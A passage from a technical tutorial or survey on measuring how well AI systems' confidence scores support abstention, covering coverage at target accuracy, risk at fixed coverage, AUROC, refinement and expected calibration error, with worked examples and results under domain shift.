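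Recent models often reach the limit of 100% coverage. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an accuracy of 92.7% when answering every question and GPT-5.4 had 92.4%, so both have 100% coverage at either an 80% or a 90% target. Their confidence scores were not equally useful, however, since accuracy on the most confident 30% of answers rose to 98.7% for Sonnet and 96.8% for GPT-5.4. Coverage at a target accuracy could show this difference only if the target were stricter.

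Coverage at a target accuracy can change abruptly when a system's base accuracy crosses the target. Suppose a system assigns confidence at random, and a new domain lowers its base accuracy from 85% to 75%. Its coverage at 80% accuracy drops from 100% to almost nothing, although its confidence ranking was uninformative in both domains.

Coverage can also be zero, or close to it, even when the score carries some information. If there are e errors near the top of the ranking, the system needs at least e/(1 − t) answers in total to meet a target accuracy of t. Two early errors require at least 10 answers for an 80% target, 20 for 90% and 200 for 99%. If errors continue at a higher rate than the target allows, selective accuracy stays below the target.

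Coverage at a strict accuracy target can be zero even when the confidence scores carry some information. Whitehead and colleagues trained a model to predict correctness from the image, without the question or the answer. Its coverage was 0.00% at risks of 1%, 5% and 10%, and 10.18% at a risk of 20%. Its AURC was 24.91, while random scores would have given about 30 on the same answers, so the image evidently helped a little.

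### Strict targets in visual question answering

The main experiment by Whitehead and colleagues used about 106,000 test questions from VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs. Besides MaxProb, they tested calibration, which rescales the model's score for each candidate answer, and a selector, a small network that predicts how correct an answer is from the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer. Their most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, had a base accuracy of 70.0% and the following coverages:

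| Confidence score | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 6.83% | 34.08% | 54.00% | 82.30% |
| Calibration | 12.43% | 36.02% | 54.03% | 82.54% |
| Selector | 15.66% | 37.92% | 55.81% | 82.74% |
| Best possible ranking | 65.71% | 71.86% | 77.79% | 87.51% |

At 20% risk, the three methods' coverage differs by at most half a point. At 1% risk, the selector answers more than twice as many questions as MaxProb. Reporting only one of these risk levels could make it look as if the selector hardly matters or as if it is a major improvement.

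The choice of target can reverse a comparison. CLIP-ViL is 2.5 points more accurate than ViLBERT, another of the models, and with MaxProb it answers more questions at 20% risk (82.3% against 77.4%). But at 1% risk, ViLBERT answers more (7.5% against 6.8%). Whitehead and colleagues also compared two uses for the same extra labelled data. At 20% risk, adding the data to CLIP-ViL's training gave slightly higher coverage than training a selector on it (83.3% against 82.3%). At 1% risk, the selector gave nearly twice the coverage (12.9% against 6.6%).

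The best possible coverages at 10% and 20% risk match a/t, but those at 5% and 1% are lower. At 1% risk, the best possible coverage is 65.7%, while a/t is 70.7%. They differ because VQA v2 gives partial credit to answers that only a few of its human annotators gave. Those answers contribute to base accuracy, but even a perfect ranking has to leave many of them out to meet a strict target. The a/t ceiling is exact only when grading is all or nothing, or when the target is loose enough to include every answer that earned some credit.

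To test abstention under domain shift, Dancette and colleagues replaced 10% of the VQA v2 questions with questions from AdVQA, which people had written specifically to defeat existing models. CLIP-ViL's base accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.4%. MaxProb's coverage fell from 33.8% to 24.2% at 5% risk, and from 5.0% to zero at 1% risk. The lower base accuracy explains little of the drop to zero, since with a perfect ranking the model could still have answered most of the questions. The adversarial questions probably put a few wrong answers near the top of the ranking, which is enough to eliminate coverage at 1% risk. A selector trained on separate data kept most of its coverage at 1% risk, which fell from 15.8% to 12.7%.

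Dancette and colleagues also trained the selector on examples from other known domains, an approach that had worked in 2020, but it made little difference. On the 90/10 mixture, with a different answering model, coverage fell from 19.0% to 18.5% at 1% risk and from 41.6% to 41.1% at 5%, but rose from 59.0% to 59.4% at 10%. They conclude that the 2020 finding does not carry over to images, although such small changes, in different directions at different targets, are weak evidence of either harm or benefit.

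Tran and colleagues use questions about videos of musical performances, which require both sound and vision. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Refinement (ACR), keeps MaxProb as the main signal and learns when to correct it. The table compares ACR with MaxProb using the same answering model, QA-TIGER, first on the ordinary test set and then on the rarer questions from a second dataset designed to test performance under data shift.

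| Test set and score | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MaxProb | 14.29% | 41.53% | 60.47% | 91.83% | 8.67 |
| Ordinary, ACR | 17.21% | 43.07% | 61.39% | 91.96% | 8.41 |
| Rare questions, MaxProb | 0.23% | 13.48% | 25.96% | 59.06% | 16.87 |
| Rare questions, ACR | 6.46% | 14.62% | 28.03% | 59.98% | 16.36 |

On the rare questions, ACR multiplies coverage at 1% risk by 28 but lowers AURC, computed from the same curves, by only 3%. Coverage at 1% risk depends entirely on the first errors in the ranking, while AURC also includes the long remainder, where the two methods hardly differ. All of these coverages assume a threshold chosen using the test answers, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, so they show what a score makes possible rather than what a deployed system would achieve.

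### Risk at fixed coverage

Some operators know in advance what coverage they need. If a support team has time to answer 20% of incoming questions, the system has to answer the other 80%, and the team needs to know what share of those answers will be wrong. Risk at fixed coverage is the error rate among the most confident share c of answers. It is the height of the risk-coverage curve at coverage c, whereas Cov@Acc is the coverage at which the curve meets the target error rate.

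Base accuracy also limits how low the risk can be at a fixed coverage. When coverage c is greater than base accuracy a, some of the answers must be wrong, and the lowest possible risk is 1 − a/c. With the 2020 average accuracy of 59.9%, no ranking could get below 25% risk at 80% coverage. But this score doesn't jump between extremes, because risk is defined at every coverage above zero and one more error among k answers changes it by only 1/k.

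*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports both scores for a method in which a language model checks its own answer. The method was tested with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Compared with a baseline that uses the average log-likelihood of the answer, the check reduced error at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% and raised coverage at 10% error from 0.9% to 46.3%. Both improvements are substantial, but the increase in coverage is fifty-fold in large part because the baseline's curve only just dipped below the 10% limit.

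A result at one coverage level may not hold at another. *Concurrent Criterion Validation* sorted language models by whether their confidence signals passed a set of validity checks. At 70% coverage, models that passed gained 3.1 percentage points of accuracy over answering everything, while models that failed lost 0.8 points. At 50% coverage, the groups did not differ significantly, partly because individual models had large accuracy changes in opposite directions. DeepSeek-R1 lost 14.3 points, and the small model Gemma 3 1B gained 12.6.

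Risk at fixed coverage is particularly useful for models trained to abstain on their own. Such a model has no threshold to adjust, so it has a single coverage and a single risk instead of a curve. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why such models are hard to compare, using the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They therefore set the threshold of an ordinary confidence filter so that it answers as many questions as the trained model, and then compare risks.

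They also split the resulting risk into parts. If c is coverage and a is the base accuracy of the original model, then

risk = (1 − a)/c − g − d(1 − c)/c.

Here g is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and d is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. A confidence filter doesn't change any answers, so g is zero. In the ten-answer list at half coverage, three of the five withheld answers are wrong, so d is 0.6 and risk is 0.4/0.5 − 0.6 = 0.2, which matches the curve.

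Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL had an average risk of 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for the original model with a filter based on how far its sampled answers agreed in meaning. The two were about equally good at choosing what to withhold (d was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the filter), so TruthRL's lower risk came from giving better answers.

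They then trained the same models purely for accuracy and added a filter based on the models' internal activations. At matched coverage, the filtered models had lower risk than three versions of TruthRL in 17 of 27 cases. Across all 27, their risk was 1.5 points lower on average. This advantage came entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower.

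## AUROC: whether right answers rank above wrong ones

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures only how well the score orders the answers, while AURC and coverage at a target accuracy also depend on how many answers the model gets right. A score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have an expected AUROC of 0.5.

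### Counting pairs

To compute AUROC, pair every right answer with every wrong one and find the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Ties get half credit, as in the formula that Zhang and colleagues use. The ten-answer list has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs:

| Rank of the wrong answer | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
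| Right answers above it | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 19 of 24 |

AUROC is therefore 19/24, or about 0.79.

AUROC weights every pair equally. Swapping the wrong answer at rank 3 with the right answer at rank 4 would correct one pair and raise AUROC by 0.042, and so would the same kind of swap at ranks 7 and 8. The first swap would improve AURC more than twice as much as the second.

Psychologists have long used an equivalent measure, the Goodman–Kruskal correlation γ, to study how well people can tell when they are right. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?*, give the conversion as γ = 2 × AUROC − 1. Without ties, γ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For the ten-answer list, γ is 0.58.

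If every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, AUROC is undefined because there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. This can be a problem in a very easy or very hard domain. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which trains models to predict whether a security filter's decisions are correct, leaves datasets with undefined AUROC out of its average. With a single wrong answer, AUROC depends entirely on where that answer ranks.

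### The ROC curve

The ROC curve plots the share of right answers the system accepts, u, against the share of wrong answers it accepts, v, at every threshold. On the ten-answer list, a threshold of 0.80 accepts four of the six right answers and one of the four wrong ones, so u is 67% and v is 25%. As the threshold falls, the curve rises by 1/6 at each right answer and moves 1/4 to the right at each wrong one. The area under the curve is again 19/24.

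If scores are random, a threshold accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate on average, so the average ROC curve follows the diagonal and has an area of 0.5. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) gives the range of AUROC as 0.5 to 1, but AUROC falls below 0.5 when a score tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

Coverage and risk follow from u, v and the base accuracy a:

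- coverage = a·u + (1 − a)·v
- risk = (1 − a)·v / coverage

At the 0.80 threshold, coverage is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, and risk is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, as on the risk-coverage curve. Converting u and v into coverage and risk requires the base accuracy, but the ROC curve does not depend on it.

### What a change of domain does to AUROC

Suppose the ten-answer system's base accuracy falls from 60% to 30% in a new domain, while the distribution of confidence scores stays the same among right answers and among wrong ones. We call this assumption fixed score distributions. The 0.80 threshold still accepts 67% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, and AUROC is still 0.79. But coverage falls from 50% to 37.5%, and risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 20% to 46.7%.

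AUROC is independent of base accuracy in the sense that a perfect confidence score always has an AUROC of 1 and an uninformative one always has 0.5. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will succeed, therefore recommends AUROC for comparing settings with different proportions of right and wrong answers. A particular confidence score's AUROC may still change in a new domain.

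Some changes come close to satisfying the assumption. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at several temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Higher temperatures lowered accuracy, but for three of the four models they hardly changed how informative the confidence score was about correctness, according to a measure related to AUROC. The subject of the questions mattered more, and confidence was least informative on science and technology for every model.

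A harder domain can also make right answers more difficult to recognise. *How to measure metacognition*, a paper on human confidence judgements, gives the extreme case of a person who guesses on every two-choice question. Half of the answers are right, but only by luck, so confidence cannot separate them from the wrong ones. The same should apply to a language model that guesses on multiple-choice questions.

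Confidence scores learned from graded examples may also rely on patterns that don't hold in other domains. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's internal activations whether a program it had written was correct, then tested them on a different programming language. Average AUROC fell from 0.886 to 0.779 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 0.851 to 0.704 for gpt-oss-20b. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. A complete reversal would turn an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The near-reversals occurred with features that compress activity across the network's layers into a single number, so richer features may be more stable.

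The code experiment also shows that a high AUROC can come mostly from recognising hard questions. For Qwen3-Coder, the probe's AUROC dropped from 0.886 to 0.553 when only programs written for the same problem were compared with each other. A probe given the problem but none of the code scored 0.891 over all pairs. Recognising hard problems helps decide when to abstain, but it doesn't help choose between two solutions to the same problem.

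The same thing can happen with whole domains in a mixed test set. In the 2020 experiment's even mixture of SQuAD and SearchQA, the model answered 81% of SQuAD questions and 18% of SearchQA questions correctly. If a confidence score gave every SQuAD answer one value and every SearchQA answer a lower one, its AUROC on the mixture would be (1 + 0.82 − 0.19)/2, or about 0.81, because about 82% of right answers but only 19% of wrong ones come from SQuAD. Within each domain, all the scores tie, so the AUROC would be 0.5. In the mixture with TriviaQA, where the accuracies are closer, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.68. An AUROC from a mixed test set should therefore be reported with the AUROC for the new domain alone.

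### Comparing rankings across models of different accuracy

In *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, Gu and Hopkins (2023) use two invented models to argue for counting pairs. Each model gives ten answers, of which model A gets six right and model B nine. They first compare the two confidence scores by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots selective accuracy against the share of right answers accepted. The AURC values in the table follow from the order of the answers in their example.

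| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| AUPR | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| Average AUPR of random scores | about 0.64 | about 0.91 |
| AURC | 0.218 | 0.143 |
| Expected AURC of random scores | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 7 of 24 | 7 of 9 |
| Refinement | 0.71 | 0.22 |

The two AUPRs are almost equal, but model A's confidence score is better than random and model B's is worse. Model B gives its only wrong answer the third-highest confidence, above seven right ones. Its AUPR is high only because nearly all of its answers are right. AURC has the same problem, since model B gets the lower (better) value despite its worse ranking.

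Refinement, the score that Gu and Hopkins propose, corrects this. If c of n answers are right, then

refinement = 1 − (pairs in the wrong order) / (c(n − c)).

The denominator is the total number of pairs, so refinement equals AUROC when there are no ties. Refinement is 1 − 7/24 = 0.71 for model A and 1 − 7/9 = 0.22 for model B. *The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) introduced an earlier score, the reversed pair proportion, which divides the same count by n². That gives 7/100 for both models, because n² does not depend on how many pairs could have been in the wrong order.

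Refinement counts a tied pair as no error, while AUROC gives it half credit. A model with the same confidence in every answer would therefore score a perfect 1 on refinement but 0.5 on AUROC. Half credit is safer for language models that state their confidence in a few round numbers, because many of their answers tie.

Galil and colleagues argue for AUROC with a more extreme example of two models that predict stock prices. The first is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. The second is right 40% of the time, and its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Their AUROCs are 0.5 and 1, but the first model has the better AURC, at 0.05 against 0.23. Galil and colleagues consider the second model's confidence better because an investor could use it to avoid every loss. But the investor would also pass up 60% of the opportunities, and one who can tolerate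 a 5% error rate might prefer the first model.

They found a similar conflict between two real image classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it couldn't reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. This is good evidence that AURC can hide a weak ranking, although coverage at 95% accuracy would also have revealed it.

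### A worse classifier with a better AUROC

In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) built an example in which a plainly worse system gets a higher AUROC. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 images. They then counted its least confident right answers as wrong, leaving all the confidence scores unchanged. Each altered classifier is no more accurate than the original at any threshold. The table gives their results as printed, and the AURC values appear to be percentages.

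| Right answers turned wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 0.605 |

AUROC improves at every step, even as accuracy and AURC get worse, because the new errors are already at the bottom of the ranking. Those 300 low-confidence predictions were right answers that ranked below many of the wrong ones, so they accounted for many of the misordered pairs. Once they become wrong, they rank below every remaining right answer, which adds nearly 2.8 million correctly ordered pairs. Given the starting value, an exact count puts the final AUROC between 96.0 and 98.0, so the printed figure is slightly too high, but the rise is certain.

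The ten-answer list also shows this effect. If the right answer at rank 8 becomes wrong and no other answer or score changes, users lose a right answer and gain nothing. Base accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. The list now has five right and five wrong answers, with 22 of 25 pairs in the right order, so AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.88. AURC worsens from 0.222 to 0.256.

Ding and colleagues conclude that AUROC is a fair comparison only when the answering models are the same, and that using it to compare different models rewards developers for sacrificing accuracy. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Models make different mistakes, so each model's confidence score has to separate a different set of right and wrong answers.

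In real models, lower accuracy doesn't generally bring a higher AUROC. Across 484 ImageNet classifiers, Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two, although there were strong correlations within families of similar models, positive in some and negative in others. The constructed example still shows that a higher AUROC does not guarantee a better system.

Gu and Hopkins use AUROC because they want to measure how good a ranking is regardless of the model's accuracy. Ding and colleagues want to know which system to use, and AUROC is not enough for that because it leaves out how many answers are right. Gu and Hopkins accept this limit. They consider refinement sufficient when methods change only the confidence score, but recommend adding AUPR when a method also changes how the model is trained.

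AUROC and AURC largely agree when two systems have the same base accuracy. Ding and colleagues prove that, in this case, one system's ROC curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere if and only if its risk-coverage curve is too. If the curves cross, AUROC and AURC can still disagree, because AURC gives more weight to confident errors.

### AUROC in current work on language models

Most research on language model uncertainty now tests how well a score ranks answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 papers, 146 of which evaluate uncertainty scores by how well they predict correctness. Of those, 81 report only ranking metrics, which in the survey include AURC and AUPR as well as AUROC. These 81 papers, more than half of the 146, therefore don't show whether a stated confidence of 80% means an 80% chance of being right.

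Other papers report AUROC alongside scores that reflect accuracy, which lets readers see whether an improvement came from better answers or better ranking. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), on models that answer questions about audio, reports AUROC, base accuracy and the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports AUROC, accuracy, calibration error and the areas under two selective-prediction curves.

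Cacioli's results on TriviaQA illustrate why AUROC needs this company. His confidence score was the average log-probability of the words in the answer.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 47.8% | 0.847 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 |

The least accurate model has the best ranking and the most accurate has the worst. If the system must answer every question, Gemma is the better choice, with an error rate of 37% against 52% for the base Llama model. Llama might do better at low coverage because of its better ranking, but these two columns alone don't show whether it does, or at what coverage. Four models are too few to establish that accuracy and ranking generally conflict. On Natural Questions, Cacioli found no rank correlation between accuracy and his related measure of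 confidence.

AUROC over a whole test set can also misrepresent how well confidence ranks the answers that users see. Liang and colleagues warn that it becomes misleading once a confidence cut-off is applied. On the ten-answer list, a threshold of 0.80 leaves four right answers and one wrong one, and the wrong answer ranks below two of the right ones and above the other two. AUROC is therefore 0.5 for the answers shown, compared with 0.79 for the full list. Much of the 0.79 came from pairs containing a low-confidence wrong answer, which the threshold removes.

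## Expected calibration error and mixed domains

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how accurate the confidence values are, which AUROC and AURC do not. A confidence score is calibrated if, among answers with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. ECE is the average gap between confidence and the actual fraction correct. It doesn't show whether a score is useful for abstention, since it can be low for a useless score and high for an excellent one. On a test set that mixes two domains, ECE can also be close to zero when the model is miscalibrated in both domains.

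### Computing ECE

To compute ECE, sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins. In each bin, compare the mean confidence with the share of right answers, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = the sum over bins of (answers in the bin / N) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

With two bins split at 0.75, the ten-answer list gives:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
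|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and above | 6 | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.028 |
| Below 0.75 | 4 | 0.588 | 0.250 | 0.338 |

ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.028 + 0.4 × 0.338, or 0.152. Mean confidence is higher than accuracy in both bins, so the system is overconfident. A reliability diagram shows the direction of the error, which ECE discards, by plotting accuracy against mean confidence for each bin. Overconfident bins lie below the diagonal.

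Most of the 0.152 comes from the lower bin. A system with a threshold of 0.75 would withhold those four answers, and the six that users saw would have a gap of 0.028. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) accounts for this by computing calibration error only on the examples that the system answers.

### Calibration and ranking

The next table uses the same ten answers with different confidence values. It adds the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better in every column except AUROC.

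| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.152 | 0.215 | 0.79 | 0.222 |
| Every score halved | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.79 | 0.222 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| 1.0 if right, 0.9 if wrong | 0.360 | 0.324 | 1 | 0.113 |

Halving the scores raises ECE but leaves AUROC, AURC and coverage at a target accuracy unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order.

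Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 produces a perfect ECE, since 60% of the answers are right. But the system can then only answer everything or nothing, so its coverage at 80% accuracy is zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite this weakness of ECE as a reason to prefer the Brier score, which penalises the constant confidence. Its Brier score is 0.240, worse than the 0.215 of the original scores.

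The last row adapts an example from Ding and colleagues, in which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but overstates the chance that the wrong ones are right. They give its ECE as 0.9, but the ECE equals 0.9 times the error rate, so it approaches 0.9 only when nearly all the answers are wrong. They also prove that a score can be perfect for both ranking and calibration only if it is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one.

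An operator with graded answers from a domain can look for a threshold that gives the desired accuracy there, whatever the scale of the scores. Calibration matters more without such answers. If the score is calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 should give a selective accuracy of at least 80%, because every accepted answer has at least an 80% chance of being right.

Tran and colleagues distinguish weak calibration, the property defined above for groups of answers with the same score, from strong calibration, which requires each score to equal the probability that the answer to that particular input is right. No score based on the same input has a lower expected AURC than a strongly calibrated one. ECE tests only weak calibration, which the constant score of 0.6 satisfies. That score is strongly calibrated only if every question is equally likely to get a right answer.

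Recalibrating a model can change how its answers rank by confidence. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the model's raw scores for the candidate answers by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. This preserves the order of the candidates for one question but can reorder the top answers to different questions. Suppose one top answer has a probability of 0.7 and 30 alternatives have 0.01 each, while another has 0.6 and a single alternative has 0.4. With T = 2, the first falls to 0.22 and the second only to 0.55, so they swap places. The example contradicts the reason Tran and colleagues give for leaving temperature scaling out of their comparison, which is that it preserves the ranking.

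### How the choice of bins changes ECE

ECE depends heavily on the bins. The ten-answer list has an ECE of 0.152 with either one bin or two, but 0.302 with bins 0.1 wide. Wider bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. For example, the right answer at 0.60 is underconfident and the two wrong answers at 0.50 and 0.55 are overconfident, but the two-bin version averages them before taking the gap between confidence and accuracy.

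Expected calibration error also depends on which bin includes the scores that fall on a boundary. The figure of 0.302 comes from putting them in the bin above, so that a score of 0.90 belongs to the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. Putting them in the bin below gives 0.268. The choice would hardly matter with thousands of varied scores, but when language models state their confidence in round numbers, many answers fall exactly on a boundary.

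Ding and colleagues found a more serious problem in the unaltered DenseNet classifier from their AUROC example. In the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, mean confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.0215. But predictions with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.91 were right 50% of the time, and those between 0.90 and 0.96 less than 73% of the time. The bin's average gap was small because most of its scores were above 0.98, where the gap was small. An operator who lowered the threshold from 0.91 to 0.90 because the bin looked accurate would add predictions that were wrong half the time.

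Narrower bins reveal such errors but add noise. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns every answer a confidence of 0.8. By chance, accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average in a bin of 10 answers, and by about 0.01 in a bin of 1,000. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these differences don't cancel out across bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that binned ECE can be either too low or too high, and that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the sample size.

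One remedy is to put the same number of answers in each bin. *Calibrated Selective Classification* does this with at most 15 bins and at least 25 examples in each. Ding and colleagues object that these bins become very wide where scores are sparse and needlessly narrow where they are dense. They instead require more answers in narrower bins, about 41 for a bin 0.1 wide and 4,100 for one 0.01 wide. This made the reliability diagram more informative, but ECE rose only slightly because most predictions were in the highest-confidence region under either scheme.

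Another variant compares each bin's accuracy with the bin's midpoint instead of its mean confidence. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model that is always right and always 100% confident then has an ECE of 0.05. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, uses this version to test small language models that answer from retrieved passages. When the passages did not contain the answer, abstaining counted as correct. One abstention policy set confidence to zero whenever it abstained, which it did on nearly all of these questions. Those responses are in the lowest bin, whose midpoint is 0.05, and almost all count as correct, so the gap is about 0.95. The reported ECE is 0.950, but it would be close to 1 with mean confidence.

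That ECE mostly reflects the decision to give abstentions a confidence of zero. The same decision helps the policy when the passages contain the answer, because abstaining then counts as wrong, which matches a confidence of zero and adds little to ECE. The policy had the lowest ECE of the five that Setiawan tested, at 0.141 compared with 0.371 for a plain prompt, but it answered only a third of the questions.

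### When miscalibration harms abstention

In the 2020 experiment, a MaxProb of 0.6 corresponded to about 80% accuracy on SQuAD but only 45% in a new domain. Kamath and colleagues note that overconfidence in the new domain does not by itself imply poor abstention there. If every score in that domain were 15 points too high, ranking the answers by score would still give the same order.

In a mixed test set, however, answers from both domains are ranked together. With a threshold of 0.6, the system shows new-domain answers that are right 45% of the time and withholds SQuAD answers at 0.59 that are probably right nearly 80% of the time. Showing 100 of those SQuAD answers in place of 100 of the new-domain answers would give users about 35 more right answers at the same coverage.

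The harm comes from the difference in miscalibration between the domains. If a given score overstated accuracy by the same amount in both, the system would be miscalibrated, but equal scores would still mean equal chances of being right. We should expect some difference whenever base accuracy falls, because the odds of a right answer fall at every confidence level even if the score distributions for right and wrong answers stay fixed.

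Part of the difference comes from grading. SQuAD gives one reference answer per question in training but accepts several in testing, so the model is right more often than its training led it to predict. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer, MaxProb was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident in the new domains.

The calibrator assigns lower confidence to out-of-domain answers, and accuracy at a given confidence differs less between SQuAD and the new domains.

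Recognising the domain is not enough, however, because a domain detector's output indicates little about which answers within each domain are right. Kamath and colleagues trained a separate model on the same inputs to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and used that probability as the confidence score. This score had an AURC of 24.23, worse than MaxProb's 20.54, and its coverage at 80% accuracy was 37.91%, compared with 48.23% for MaxProb.

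### Opposite errors can cancel in a mixed test set

ECE on the mixed test set can be low even when confidence is too low on SQuAD and too high in the new domain. If answers with a MaxProb of 0.6 come equally from the two domains, with accuracies of 80% on SQuAD and 45% in the new domain, their pooled accuracy is (80% + 45%)/2 = 62.5%. That is only 2.5 points from the stated 60%, although confidence is 20 points too low on SQuAD and 15 points too high in the new domain. Averaging these two gaps gives 17.5 points, seven times the pooled figure.

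The equal split is an assumption for the arithmetic. MaxProb tends to be lower out of domain, so the real bin may contain more new-domain answers. If a share s of the bin comes from SQuAD, the bin's accuracy is 45% + 35% × s. When s is about 43%, the accuracy is 60% and the bin would look perfectly calibrated.

The bin's apparent calibration, and therefore pooled ECE, would also change with the mixture of questions, even if the model stayed the same. The bin would be overconfident by 11.5 points if 10% of its answers came from SQuAD, and underconfident by 16.5 points if 90% did.

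If the bins are the same, the pooled ECE is never higher than the average of the separate domain ECEs, weighted by the number of questions. It is lower whenever the model is overconfident on one domain and underconfident on another within the same bin, because these errors cancel. Narrower bins don't solve this problem, because SQuAD and new-domain answers can have exactly the same score.

### The effect of the mixing ratio

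If the difference between domains is what harms MaxProb, the calibrator's advantage should disappear when all the questions come from one domain. Kamath and colleagues tested this by varying the share of SQuAD questions from 0% to 100%. The calibrator's advantage in AURC was close to zero at both ends and largest for mixtures in between.

At 0% SQuAD, all the test questions come from a domain where MaxProb is overconfident, so its ECE should be high, but the calibrator ranks the answers hardly any better than MaxProb does. Overconfidence alone is therefore a poor guide to how much abstention can improve.

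Kamath and colleagues made the calibrator's task somewhat easier than it would be in practice by changing the mixture in its training data along with the mixture in the test set. A developer may not know how many unfamiliar questions users will ask. The experiment doesn't show how the calibrator would perform if it were trained on an even mixture and then tested almost entirely on new-domain questions.

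### Accuracy in each domain at a pooled target

A system can meet an accuracy target on a mixed test set while falling far short of it in one domain. The table shows this for thresholds that give 80% and 90% accuracy overall, using accuracies from Kamath and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from overall coverage and the published share of answered questions from each domain. They are approximate because both inputs are averages over several test sets.

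| Target and method | Accuracy on SQuAD | Accuracy in the new domain | SQuAD questions answered | New-domain questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, MaxProb | 92.45% | 58.00% | 59% | 37% |
| 80%, calibrator | 89.09% | 59.55% | 76% | 36% |
| 90%, MaxProb | 97.42% | 71.20% | 29% | 14% |
| 90%, calibrator | 94.35% | 72.30% | 46% | 13% |

At the 80% accuracy target, about two in five of the new-domain answers shown to users are wrong, with both MaxProb and the calibrator. New-domain answers are well under half of all answers shown, but they account for roughly 78% of the errors with MaxProb and 64% with the calibrator.

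The calibrator's higher coverage comes almost entirely from SQuAD, where it answers about 76% of questions, compared with 59% for MaxProb. MaxProb withholds many good SQuAD answers to keep overall accuracy at 80%, and the calibrator recovers a large share of them. Someone who asks only new-domain questions would notice little improvement, because coverage is about the same and accuracy is only 1.55 points higher.

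Researchers should therefore report coverage, selective accuracy and ECE for each domain at the shared threshold, as well as the pooled scores. The people who assemble a mixed test set know which domain each question comes from, so they can calculate these figures. Without the separate figures, a reader could assume that every user gets 80% accuracy, when users in the new domain get less than 60%.

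### Language models on unfamiliar questions

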